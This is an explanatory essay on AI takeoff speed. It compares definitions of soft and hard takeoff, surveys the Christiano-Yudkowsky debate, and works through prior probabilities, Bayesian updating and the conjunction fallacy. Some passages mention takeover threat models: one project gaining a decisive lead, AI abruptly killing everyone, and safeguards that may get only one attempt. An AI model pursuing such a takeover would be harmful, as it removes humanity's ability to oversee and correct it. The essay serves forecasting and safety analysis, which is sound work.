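# Soft and Hard AI Takeoff: Setting Prior Probabilities for the Speed of the Transition

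## What soft and hard takeoff mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, while a hard takeoff lasts minutes to months. These time spans come from the glossary of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate has taken place. Older texts often use "slow" for soft and "fast" or "foom" for hard. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so a forecaster has to start with some probability for each kind and then decide how much particular arguments and observations should change it.

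The idea of an AI takeoff predates the term. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published a paper on an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a technological singularity to that paper. The debate over speed took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a live debate in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff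 Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual transition like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his December 2008 post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that AI improving itself would either peter out or explode, with only a narrow "soft takeoff keyhole" in between. In a February 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend), shifted the debate to the years before very powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later went through that essay almost line by line.

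### Duration, jumps and self-improvement

The terms "soft" and "hard" combine three questions: how long takeoff lasts, whether progress jumps along the way, and whether research done by AI drives it. People who agree on one of these can disagree on the other two.

Katja Grace, a researcher, proposed a fairly exact definition of a jump, or discontinuity, which Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) reproduces. A discontinuity occurs when a single advance pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to reach the same level. If scores on a test have been rising two points a year and one new program adds thirty, that is a fifteen-year discontinuity. Choosing the trend always requires judgement. An observer in 1800 who extrapolated the previous century's growth would have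 badly underestimated growth in the next century.

Progress can be very fast without any jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the points a millimetre away. Similarly, a quantity that has always doubled every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without leaving its trend.

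Recursive self-improvement means AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, in repeated rounds. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a good reason to doubt that this alone implies a jump. The argument from self-improvement shows that progress will be rapid once AI exceeds humans in all the relevant skills, but not how the pace rises before then. If weak AI speeds up research a little and better AI speeds it up more, the pace rises steadily. A jump requires the further premise that self-improvement goes from impossible to possible at some threshold, much as a nuclear pile goes critical.

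Takeoff could also be short without self-improvement. One commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* imagines that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and that superintelligence takes 10³⁴. That is about three times as many, so developers might get from one to the other in a year just by buying more chips.

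### Three ways to draw the line

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in ordinary clock time, from when a system reaches roughly human level to when it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, his scheme counts a takeoff as fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, which leaves weeks unclassified. His boundaries also differ from everyday usage, since a three-month takeoff is moderate in his scheme but hard in LessWrong's. Tobias Baumann, whose view Barnett also records, objects more fundamentally that there may be no single moment at which to start the clock, because AI will probably pass humans in some fields long before others. He would instead track the share of the world's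 economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for.

Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of gross world product, the world's total economic output, rather than by a human-level threshold. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise precede a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent, while at the recent rate of about 3 per cent a doubling takes some 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve far faster growth than anything in living memory. In a third case, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", world output never doubles within a year.

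Davidson (2023) gives the third definition in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He counts the years between when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

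Davidson admits that 20 per cent is a fairly arbitrary place to start. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI could already be transforming the economy. Labour receives about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so automating 20 per cent of work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

| Definition | Starts | Ends | Soft or slow | Hard or fast |
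|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI of roughly human level | AI far beyond humanity's combined intellect | Decades or centuries (moderate: months or years) | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | No starting threshold | First one-year doubling of world output | A complete four-year doubling comes first | No four-year doubling comes first |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | No fixed boundary; the answer is a number of years | No fixed boundary |

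Davidson measures the run-up to human-level AI, because he thinks the larger disagreement lies there, and Bostrom measures the time from about that point onwards. If the first stretch took ten years and the second took one month, Davidson would report a ten-year takeoff and Bostrom a one-month takeoff. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that differing definitions also produce much of the apparent disagreement among forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, though a good deal remains when everyone uses the same definition.

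### Soft by one measure, hard by another

Two of these definitions can disagree about the same course of events. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* models the economy as an AI-driven part and everything else, with the AI part growing faster until it dominates. For most of that time, the AI part is too small to noticeably affect the total.

Suppose AI reaches human ability in year 0, when the rest of the world economy produces $100 trillion and grows at 3 per cent a year. Computing power is scarce, so AI at first produces only $0.1 trillion, but its output grows fivefold every year. Its abilities also improve steadily and are far beyond human by year 6.

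| Year | Rest of economy ($ trillion) | AI part ($ trillion) | Total ($ trillion) | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | – |
| 1 | 103.0 | 0.5 | 103.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 2.5 | 108.6 | 5% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 12.5 | 121.8 | 12% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 62.5 | 175.1 | 44% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 312.5 | 428.4 | 145% |

This takeoff is soft by duration, since it lasts six years, though Bostrom would call it moderate. It is hard by Christiano's test because output more than doubles between years 4 and 5, after rising by only 75 per cent over the previous four years. This happens without a sudden jump, since the AI part grows by the same factor every year. If that factor were three instead of five, output would double over four years before it doubled in one, and the same six-year takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test.

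AI's capabilities can also take off quickly while its economic effects arrive slowly. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff, in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, in how AI changes the world. AI might surpass human ability within a month but be kept out of most industries by regulation and safety concerns, which might then ease over decades. In an extreme case, economic growth would not change until it was too late to matter. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

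### Why "slow" can mean sooner

Christiano's slow takeoff is a claim about the period before superintelligence, when weaker AI systems would already be changing the economy a great deal. In a fast takeoff, those systems would matter little, and the world would look fairly ordinary until the decisive system appeared.

Gradual progress may also make the decisive system arrive sooner, since useful AI can help to build its successors. Suppose the remaining research would take human researchers ten years working alone. It still takes ten years if AI contributes nothing until the end, but only seven and a half if AI doubles the pace from the halfway point, because the second half then takes two and a half years instead of five. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes the general point that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for it, because earlier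 systems did less to speed up the research.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's "larger impact, sooner" phrasing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect large effects to come later, and the date at which superintelligence comes within reach depends on one's view of how intelligence scales. He has a point about dates, since "sooner" holds only when both sides assume superintelligence is equally hard to reach, and they rarely do. But his objection doesn't refute Christiano's claim under that assumption, and people still tend to hear "slow" as "far off". To avoid this confusion, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

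### What hangs on the answer

The length of takeoff largely determines how much warning people get. A takeoff lasting several years may include what the *Takeoff speeds report* calls warning shots, clear signs of danger before the point of no return. It would also give researchers time to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. A short takeoff leaves less time for the technology to spread, so fewer companies or governments are likely to have it, and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive lead.

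Takeoff speed also affects how much chance there is to correct mistakes. Much current safety work consists of testing systems and fixing their faults. The French AI safety centre CeSIA warns that a fast takeoff might allow only one attempt, in which case safeguards would have to work the first time. Even a gradual start may help less than hoped. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a takeoff that is soft until AI comes close to human generality and hard from then on. Policy-makers would have had warning, but safety methods that worked on the earlier, narrower systems might fail on the new one. Sarma and colleagues say that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They want AI companies to monitor how much AI is speeding up the companies' own research, which they consider the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains.

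### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A prior is the credence that person holds before taking a given body of evidence or argument into account. Evidence then moves it according to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

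new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster is sure that some takeoff will happen and gives a 20 per cent probability to a hard one and 80 per cent to a soft one, so the odds on hard are 1 to 4. AI companies then report that AI has doubled the speed of their research within a year. The forecaster judges that the chance of such a report was 60 per cent if a hard takeoff is coming and 20 per cent if a soft one is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the forecaster's probability of a hard takeoff rises to 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

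A second forecaster who started at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, and who reads the evidence the same way, ends at odds of 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. The two forecasters' final estimates differ by a factor of three only because their priors differ.

A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one takes the earlier evidence as given, so two reports of the same speed-up do not count twice. The odds also compare only soft and hard takeoff. Somebody who gives 20 per cent to no takeoff, 16 per cent to hard and 64 per cent to soft has the same hard-to-soft odds of 1 to 4 as the first forecaster, but a lower credence in both.

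## How to spread credence before hearing any arguments

The two forecasters in the last example started at 20 and 5 per cent, and Bayes' rule cannot settle which starting point was right. The oldest method for choosing one is the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour one alternative over another should give each the same probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, although he was critical of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors, because everyone agrees on what the alternatives are and each door gets a probability of one third.

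Takeoff has no obvious list of alternatives, so forecasters with the same information can arrive at different priors by dividing up the possibilities differently. A forecaster who splits credence equally between "soft" and "hard" gives each 50 per cent. Adding "no takeoff" as a third option lowers hard to 33 per cent. Another forecaster might split credence equally among the units of time in the usual definitions. Five of these (minutes to months) are hard and two (years and decades) are soft, which gives hard takeoff 71 per cent.

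John Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, takes an example of the same fault from Keynes. If we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, indifference gives France a probability of one third. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", France gets one half, though we have learned nothing new about the man. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that a finite list can be the wrong list to be indifferent about, although people sometimes think this trouble arises only with continuous quantities such as length.

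### Years or factors of ten

A more careful forecaster might drop the labels and spread credence over durations. Suppose takeoff will last somewhere between one day and 100 years, and count it as hard if it lasts less than a year. A prior that is uniform in calendar time gives every year of that range the same credence, so the probability of a hard takeoff is the share of the range that lies below one year:

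(1 year − 1 day) / (100 years − 1 day) ≈ 1%

A log-uniform prior, which is uniform in the logarithm of duration, gives the same credence to equal ratios. The stretch from one to ten years gets as much as the stretch from ten to 100. Measured in days, one year is 365.25 and 100 years is 36,525, so the probability of less than a year is:

log(365.25) / log(36,525) ≈ 56%

Each factor of ten in duration gets about 22 per cent of the probability, and more than half of the total falls below one year. If the shortest possible takeoff is an hour instead of a day, the range includes more short durations, and the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year rises to about 66 per cent.

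An example in philosopher Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* suggests yet another answer. Sue drives 100 miles, which takes her between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every average speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. A forecaster could likewise spread credence evenly over the speed of takeoff, defined as one divided by its duration. If takeoff lasts between one day and 100 years, its speed is between 0.01 and 365.25 per year, and nearly all of the credence goes to takeoffs shorter than a year.

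| How the forecaster spreads credence | Shortest takeoff allowed | Probability of less than a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over two labels | – | 50% |
| Equally over seven units of time | – | 71% |
| Uniformly over duration | One day | 1% |
| Log-uniformly over duration | One month | 35% |
| Log-uniformly over duration | One day | 56% |
| Log-uniformly over duration | One hour | 66% |
| Uniformly over speed | One day | 99.7% |

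### What could justify one scale over another

In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that people with the same knowledge should assign the same probabilities. He imagined two observers who want to know the rate of some process and whose watches run at different speeds. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they should write down the same prior, each in their own units. The only prior that allows this has a density proportional to 1/x at any value x. The course notes *Ignorance pdfs* use a change of variable to show that this is the log-uniform prior.

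The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already recommended the log-uniform prior because it keeps its form when a quantity is replaced by one of its powers. This matters for takeoff because speed is duration to the power of minus one. A log-uniform forecaster gets 56 per cent whether the prior is set on speed or duration, while a uniform forecaster gets 1 per cent from one and 99.7 per cent from the other. Jaynes would allow a uniform prior for a quantity whose zero point is arbitrary, such as a calendar date, so it may suit the question of when takeoff will begin. But a uniform prior on how long takeoff lasts amounts to a strong opinion, with 90 per cent credence in more than a decade and 50 per cent in more than half a century.

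The log-uniform prior has weaknesses too. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) calls Jeffreys's rule the most widely accepted solution for such quantities but notes that many people view it with suspicion, because over all positive numbers the total probability is infinite instead of 1, which breaks the standard axioms. Jaynes took this as a sign that complete ignorance is an idealisation. Nobody facing a practical problem considers the size of an atom and the size of a galaxy equally plausible, so a real prior has limits. But for takeoff, the result depends heavily on those limits. Moving the shortest duration from a month to an hour nearly doubles the probability of a hard takeoff, and only facts about AI can justify choosing one over the other.

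Norton thinks the argument from the two watches fails even on its own terms. An observer counting in minutes always gets a sixtieth of the number that an observer counting in seconds gets. Both can know this, so their states of knowledge differ. He also shows that extreme ignorance creates more symmetries than any probability distribution can satisfy, and concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, so a prior can express partial ignorance at best. His first objection seems minor here, since switching from minutes to seconds gives no reason to prefer any other scale. The second is harder to avoid, and it means that a forecaster who picks a scale is making a claim about takeoff.

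Philosophers have argued over the principle of indifference since the 1880s, when the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. He applied the principle in three ways and got 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. Jaynes thought that symmetry picked out one of these answers, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) derives all three from the same symmetries he used. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, examines the main attempts at a solution and finds that they fail.

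Shackel objects that averaging over all the candidate priors does not escape Bertrand's paradox, because the average needs weights and choosing them raises the same problem. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) answers that every weighting which treats portions of equal size alike produces the same average. That may work for chords, where geometry supplies a notion of equal size. With durations, the dispute is over what counts as equal size, for example whether the step from one day to two days is as big as the step from one year to two years.

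### Starting from the mechanism

Huemer instead proposes spreading credence evenly over the variable that explains the others. Causes explain their effects, so in Sue's case the rule applies to her speed, which determines how long the trip takes. The duration of a takeoff is also an effect. If AI does the research, the cause is how strongly each improvement speeds up the next.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out what follows in a model where AI improves at a rate proportional to its current level raised to a power. Call that power the returns exponent, r. When r is above 1, growth accelerates until the model reaches infinity and breaks down. Without randomness, the time this takes is:

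T = 1 / ((r − 1) × g)

Here g is the initial growth rate. If AI's level at first doubles about every 4.5 months, g is 0.154 per month, and an r of 1.39 gives a T of 16.7 months.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that r lies between 1 and 2 and spreads credence evenly over that range. T is then less than a year if r is above 1.54 (a 46 per cent probability) and more than ten years if r is below 1.054 (5 per cent). Beyond the first few months, a wait ten times as long is a tenth as likely. Li and colleagues prove that very long waits follow the same pattern when improvements arrive at random, provided the forecaster's credence does not fall to zero as r approaches 1. The log-uniform prior assigns equal probability to one to ten years and ten to 100 years, whereas this one assigns them 49 and 5 per cent.

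The formula makes r − 1 proportional to 1/T, so this is the uniform-speed prior again. It gives 46 per cent instead of 99.7 only because a cap of 2 on r rules out anything shorter than six and a half months. If r could be anywhere from 0 to 2, half the credence would go to no explosion, and the 46 per cent would fall to 23. Anyone using Huemer's rule must therefore still choose a range for r, but research can measure r, while no experiment will show that the logarithm was the correct scale. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

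### Whether hard takeoff implies a forecast

The choice of scale also affects likelihood ratios. Christiano argued about this online in 2023 with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thought that takeoff would probably be fast. Christiano wrote that on the slow view, general AI systems will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while on the fast view they will be earning less by then. He guessed between $10 million and $10 trillion for the fast view and spread the probability evenly over the six factors of ten in that range. He also estimated that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which was already past the first two of the six.

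On the slow view, revenue was certain to pass $1 billion before takeoff. On Christiano's version of the fast view, the chance was two-thirds, so passing $1 billion favours the slow view by a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2. A forecaster who began with 20 per cent on the fast view drops to 14 per cent. At $100 billion, revenue has grown through four of the six factors of ten, the ratio is 3 to 1, and the same forecaster drops to 8 per cent.

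Byrnes rejected the calculation. He did not regard large language models as early versions of the AI that would take off, so his belief in a fast takeoff did not imply any particular revenue for them. He compared that belief to the law of conservation of energy, which cannot be used to predict the half-life of tritium. It would be silly to treat the law as grounds for spreading credence evenly over half-lives from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe. To forecast AI revenue, he would look at what the systems do and how big the markets are. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so he thought $1 billion had been easy to predict, whatever one believed about takeoff.

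Christiano replied that believing in fast takeoff means predicting that less advanced AI will not transform the world first, so some level of AI revenue must count as evidence against it. Byrnes could put all his probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and he would then change his mind entirely within that range, but Christiano asked what principle made $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

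Byrnes is right that believing in fast takeoff doesn't require spreading probability evenly. Someone who believed in fast takeoff and still gave a 95 per cent chance to revenue passing $1 billion would face a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 against their view if it did. But Christiano is right that there has to be some spread, and that a forecaster who never states one can never turn out to be wrong. He accepted that his test is one-sided, since growing revenue can only count against fast takeoff. In the same way, if Alice expects the world to end at noon and Bob expects it to end at a random moment before noon, every uneventful minute counts against Bob.

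### Sharing credence among strange futures

In another exchange, a critic questioned how confident Christiano could be in gradual progress. Christiano replied that he gave about 30 per cent to a fast takeoff by his own definition and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines, and asked whether that was really so confident. He gave similar probabilities to other futures that seemed about as strange to him, such as no explosive growth at all, very rapid growth with only moderate automation of thinking, or a single power taking control and halting growth early. Someone who wants to stay open to all of these possibilities cannot give each of them half of their credence.

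This is a good answer to the charge of overconfidence, because a low figure for one unusual future can come from taking many others seriously. But it cannot show that the figure is correct. Five equally strange futures get 20 per cent each, but if "no explosive growth" is split into war, regulation and technical stagnation, there are seven, with about 14 per cent each. The example of the man from France has the same problem. A believer in hard takeoff could just as well split that into several versions and give each one a share.

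### Who bears the burden of proof

People often respond to a surprising forecast by demanding very good arguments for it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky examines this reaction to the claim that AI will transform the world this century. He suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" usually mean that some simple way of looking at it makes it appear very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the huge number of start-ups that didn't become Google. On this view, the burden of proof is a prior probability. A claim that starts at 5 per cent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach even odds, while one that starts at 20 per cent needs a ratio of 4.

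Karnofsky considers priors for timelines, meaning when advanced AI will arrive. One comes from a report that imagines a forecaster who went into isolation when AI research began. Once a year she hears how long people have been trying, how much they have invested and whether they have succeeded. The simplest rule for such a case is Laplace's, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt after N straight failures at 1/(N + 2). After 65 failed years, that would be 1/67, or about 1.5 per cent, for the following year. The report adapts rules of this kind and estimates an 8 per cent chance of success by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimates for those dates were higher, at more than 10 per cent and about two-thirds, but close enough for him to conclude that the burden of proof is not enormous.

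This calculation does not work for takeoff speed. It requires a run of failures, and the decades without human-level AI are failures to start a takeoff, so they contain no information about how long one lasts once it starts.

A general suspicion of wild claims gives only limited reason to favor soft takeoff over hard takeoff, because it applies to both. Even in a soft takeoff, the world economy doubles in four years. If a forecaster halves her credence in both because both seem strange, the odds between them don't change. Forecasters should put a special burden of proof on hard takeoff only if they have a reason to think speed itself is unlikely, such as a record of gradual change in comparable cases. Anyone who claims that takeoff will surely take decades needs the same kind of argument.

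Karnofsky also warns against overly general rules. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule that would reliably lead them to deny it is dangerous. A blanket refusal to believe in sudden change has the same problem, because it would lead people to deny a sudden change even while living through one.

### Reference class tennis

Forecasters who use a record of comparable cases must decide which cases are comparable. In "reference class tennis", each side keeps citing the set of past cases that favours its own conclusion. Christiano cites fields with a lot of money and effort in them, where he says that most progress is gradual. Yudkowsky has pointed to small start-ups that succeeded where large companies failed. Once forecasters agree on a reference class, they can count how often jumps happened in it, but they can't determine which class AI belongs to by counting.

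Christiano's critic noticed that people can keep arguing over the reference class even after the event. Suppose a small group invents a new technique and AI leaps ahead. A defender of gradual progress could say that the rule still holds, because AI was a crowded field but the new technique was not. Christiano replied that he would count it as a surprise if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods at any task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. This rules out the defense because it defines the class by the task, which, unlike the winning technology, people can name in advance.

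Each side can also choose what to measure. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The AI's IQ grows at the same rate every year, but its effects on ordinary life come in one enormous jump. This is one reason Yudkowsky finds smooth trends in past technologies less reassuring than Christiano does.

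### Counting the same knowledge twice

A forecaster can count the same fact twice, once in choosing her prior and again in updating it. Suppose she begins with the log-uniform prior from one month to 100 years, which gives 35 per cent to hard takeoff. She then decides that software's ability to copy itself in minutes makes a hard takeoff three times as likely relative to a soft one, which raises her credence to 62 per cent. If the same fact had also led her to lower the prior's shortest duration to an hour, she would have started from 66 per cent, and the factor of three would have raised her credence to 86 per cent.

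The forecaster in isolation is meant to prevent this. She knows so little about AI that almost any argument about it will be new to her. Real forecasters have already read the arguments, so a hunch of "maybe 30 per cent" probably reflects most of them.

Evidence can overlap in the same way. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models could do should change their mind, but he couldn't see what the $1 billion of revenue added after that. Christiano valued the figure as a measure of how general and useful the systems were. If so, someone who has never used one should change their view much more in response to the figure than someone who has already taken the systems' abilities into account.

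### Rules for choosing a prior

1. Fix the event in numbers, including where the clock starts and stops, and give "no takeoff" its own share. With 20 per cent on no takeoff and the log-uniform prior from one day to 100 years on the rest, hard takeoff gets 45 per cent and soft gets 35.
2. Spread credence over the logarithm of duration unless there is a definite reason for another scale. If there is a believable model of what sets the duration, put the prior on the quantity that drives the model.
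3. Write down the shortest and longest durations allowed, with a reason for each. Any reason that concerns AI is now part of the prior and cannot return later as evidence.
4. Repeat the calculation with a rival prior that a sensible opponent would accept. A likelihood ratio of 3 turns 35 per cent into 62 and 66 per cent into 86, so a conclusion that needs only "more likely than not" survives, and one that needs 80 per cent does not. Where no single prior is defensible, report the whole range.
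5. Choose the reference class by the task, before looking up how often jumps occurred in it.
6. For each hypothesis, state in advance how probable the next observation is. Someone who gives revenue of $1 trillion before takeoff a 90 per cent chance on the soft view and 45 per cent on the hard view has agreed to halve the odds on hard if it happens. If it becomes clear that it won't happen, the same figures multiply those odds by 5.5.

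## How extra conditions lower the probability of a scenario

The priors so far cover only how long takeoff lasts. Most descriptions of takeoff also include what sets it off, who is ahead and what the world looks like beforehand, and each added detail makes the whole description less likely to come true.

This follows from the conjunction rule: the probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that A happens, because every future containing both is also a future containing A. As the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out, the rule holds whether or not A and B are independent. To find out how much an added condition costs, a forecaster needs the conditional form:

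P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If a hard takeoff has a probability of 40 per cent, and a hard takeoff would have a 70 per cent chance of starting in the United States, then a hard takeoff that starts in the United States has a probability of 28 per cent. Each further condition multiplies the result by the probability of that condition given all the earlier ones. A condition that is certain given the earlier ones leaves the probability unchanged.

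### Why detailed stories seem more likely

People often judge a scenario more likely when conditions are added to it. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

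The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57 per cent rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When the researchers offered a hypothetical $10 bet instead, 56 per cent bet on the less likely option. Training in statistics helped, but in one group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent still made the mistake.

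Knowing the subject helped much less. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors medical cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average, 91 per cent ranked the common and rare symptoms together as more probable than the rare one alone. Students made the same error with $25 at stake on rolls of a die with coloured faces. 65 per cent bet on a sequence of six rolls that contained a five-roll sequence from the same list, and so could not be more probable than it.

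The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 per cent to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, to a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Students likewise gave 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown over 1,000 people, but 3.1 per cent to a flood on that scale caused by an earthquake in California.

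Tversky and Kahneman explain this by arguing that a cause makes its effect easy to imagine. People naturally ask how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded, and their answer raises their estimate of the chance that both would happen. In another of their experiments, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29 per cent when the man over 55 was a second, unrelated man.

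No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have alerted one group to a danger that the other had overlooked, in which case the other group's 0.14 per cent was the worse estimate. A vivid story about AI can similarly persuade a forecaster that some route to a hard takeoff is more likely than she had thought. If it does, she should raise her credence in hard takeoff as a whole by at least as much as she raises her credence in the story, unless she has also found a reason to think the other routes less likely.

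Yudkowsky calls these extra conditions burdensome details. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Burdensome details*, each detail needs enough evidence of its own, but a forecaster can sum over any detail she makes no claim about. She can estimate the chance of a hard takeoff without knowing which country it will start in, because the total includes every country. Evidence for one part of a scenario also doesn't support the rest. A measurement showing that AI speeds up AI research makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but it provides little evidence about whether one company will have no close competitors.

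### Four conditions in the classic stories

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issawiki, breaks several well-known scenarios into the same four yes-or-no questions. It covers the scenarios of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as a large collection of separate services.

| Scenario | Large changes in the world beforehand? | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | One project far ahead? |
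|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hanson's slow takeoff | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Drexler's AI services | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Kokotajlo's scenario | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A forecaster who is sure that some takeoff will happen but has no idea about any of the four answers might give each a 50 per cent chance. If she treats them as independent, the classic hard takeoff has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

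But the answers are surely not independent. A sudden jump leaves less time for the world to change beforehand, and whoever makes the jump may gain a large lead. Suppose she gives little visible change beforehand 50 per cent, an intelligence explosion 80 per cent given that, a discontinuity 70 per cent given both, and one project far ahead 70 per cent given all three. Then the probability is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 20%

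That is more than three times the first figure for the same scenario. Even this may be too low, depending on what "discontinuity" means. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* uses the word to mean one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined. Under that definition, the last condition is nearly certain once a discontinuity happens, and the total probability is almost 28 per cent. If a discontinuity is only a jump above the past trend, several projects could make the jump together, so the last condition still lowers the probability.

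### Comparing stories with stories

The conjunction rule lowers the probability of a detailed story about slow progress exactly as much as that of an equally detailed story about fast progress, so a figure of 6 or even 20 per cent for a detailed hard takeoff scenario is not a strong argument for soft takeoff. Christiano's scenario also specifies answers to all four questions, so it too gets about 6 per cent if the conditions are independent and each has a probability of 50 per cent. If the forecaster instead gives large changes beforehand 50 per cent, an explosion 80 per cent given those, no discontinuity 70 per cent given both, and no project far ahead 70 per cent given all three, Christiano's scenario comes to about 20 per cent.

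To compare hard takeoff with soft, a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of all the scenarios in each class. If Yudkowsky's classic hard takeoff has a probability of 20 per cent, the probability of soft takeoff is well below 80 per cent, because much of the remainder belongs to hard takeoffs that differ from his in some detail, such as one in which two companies race ahead together.

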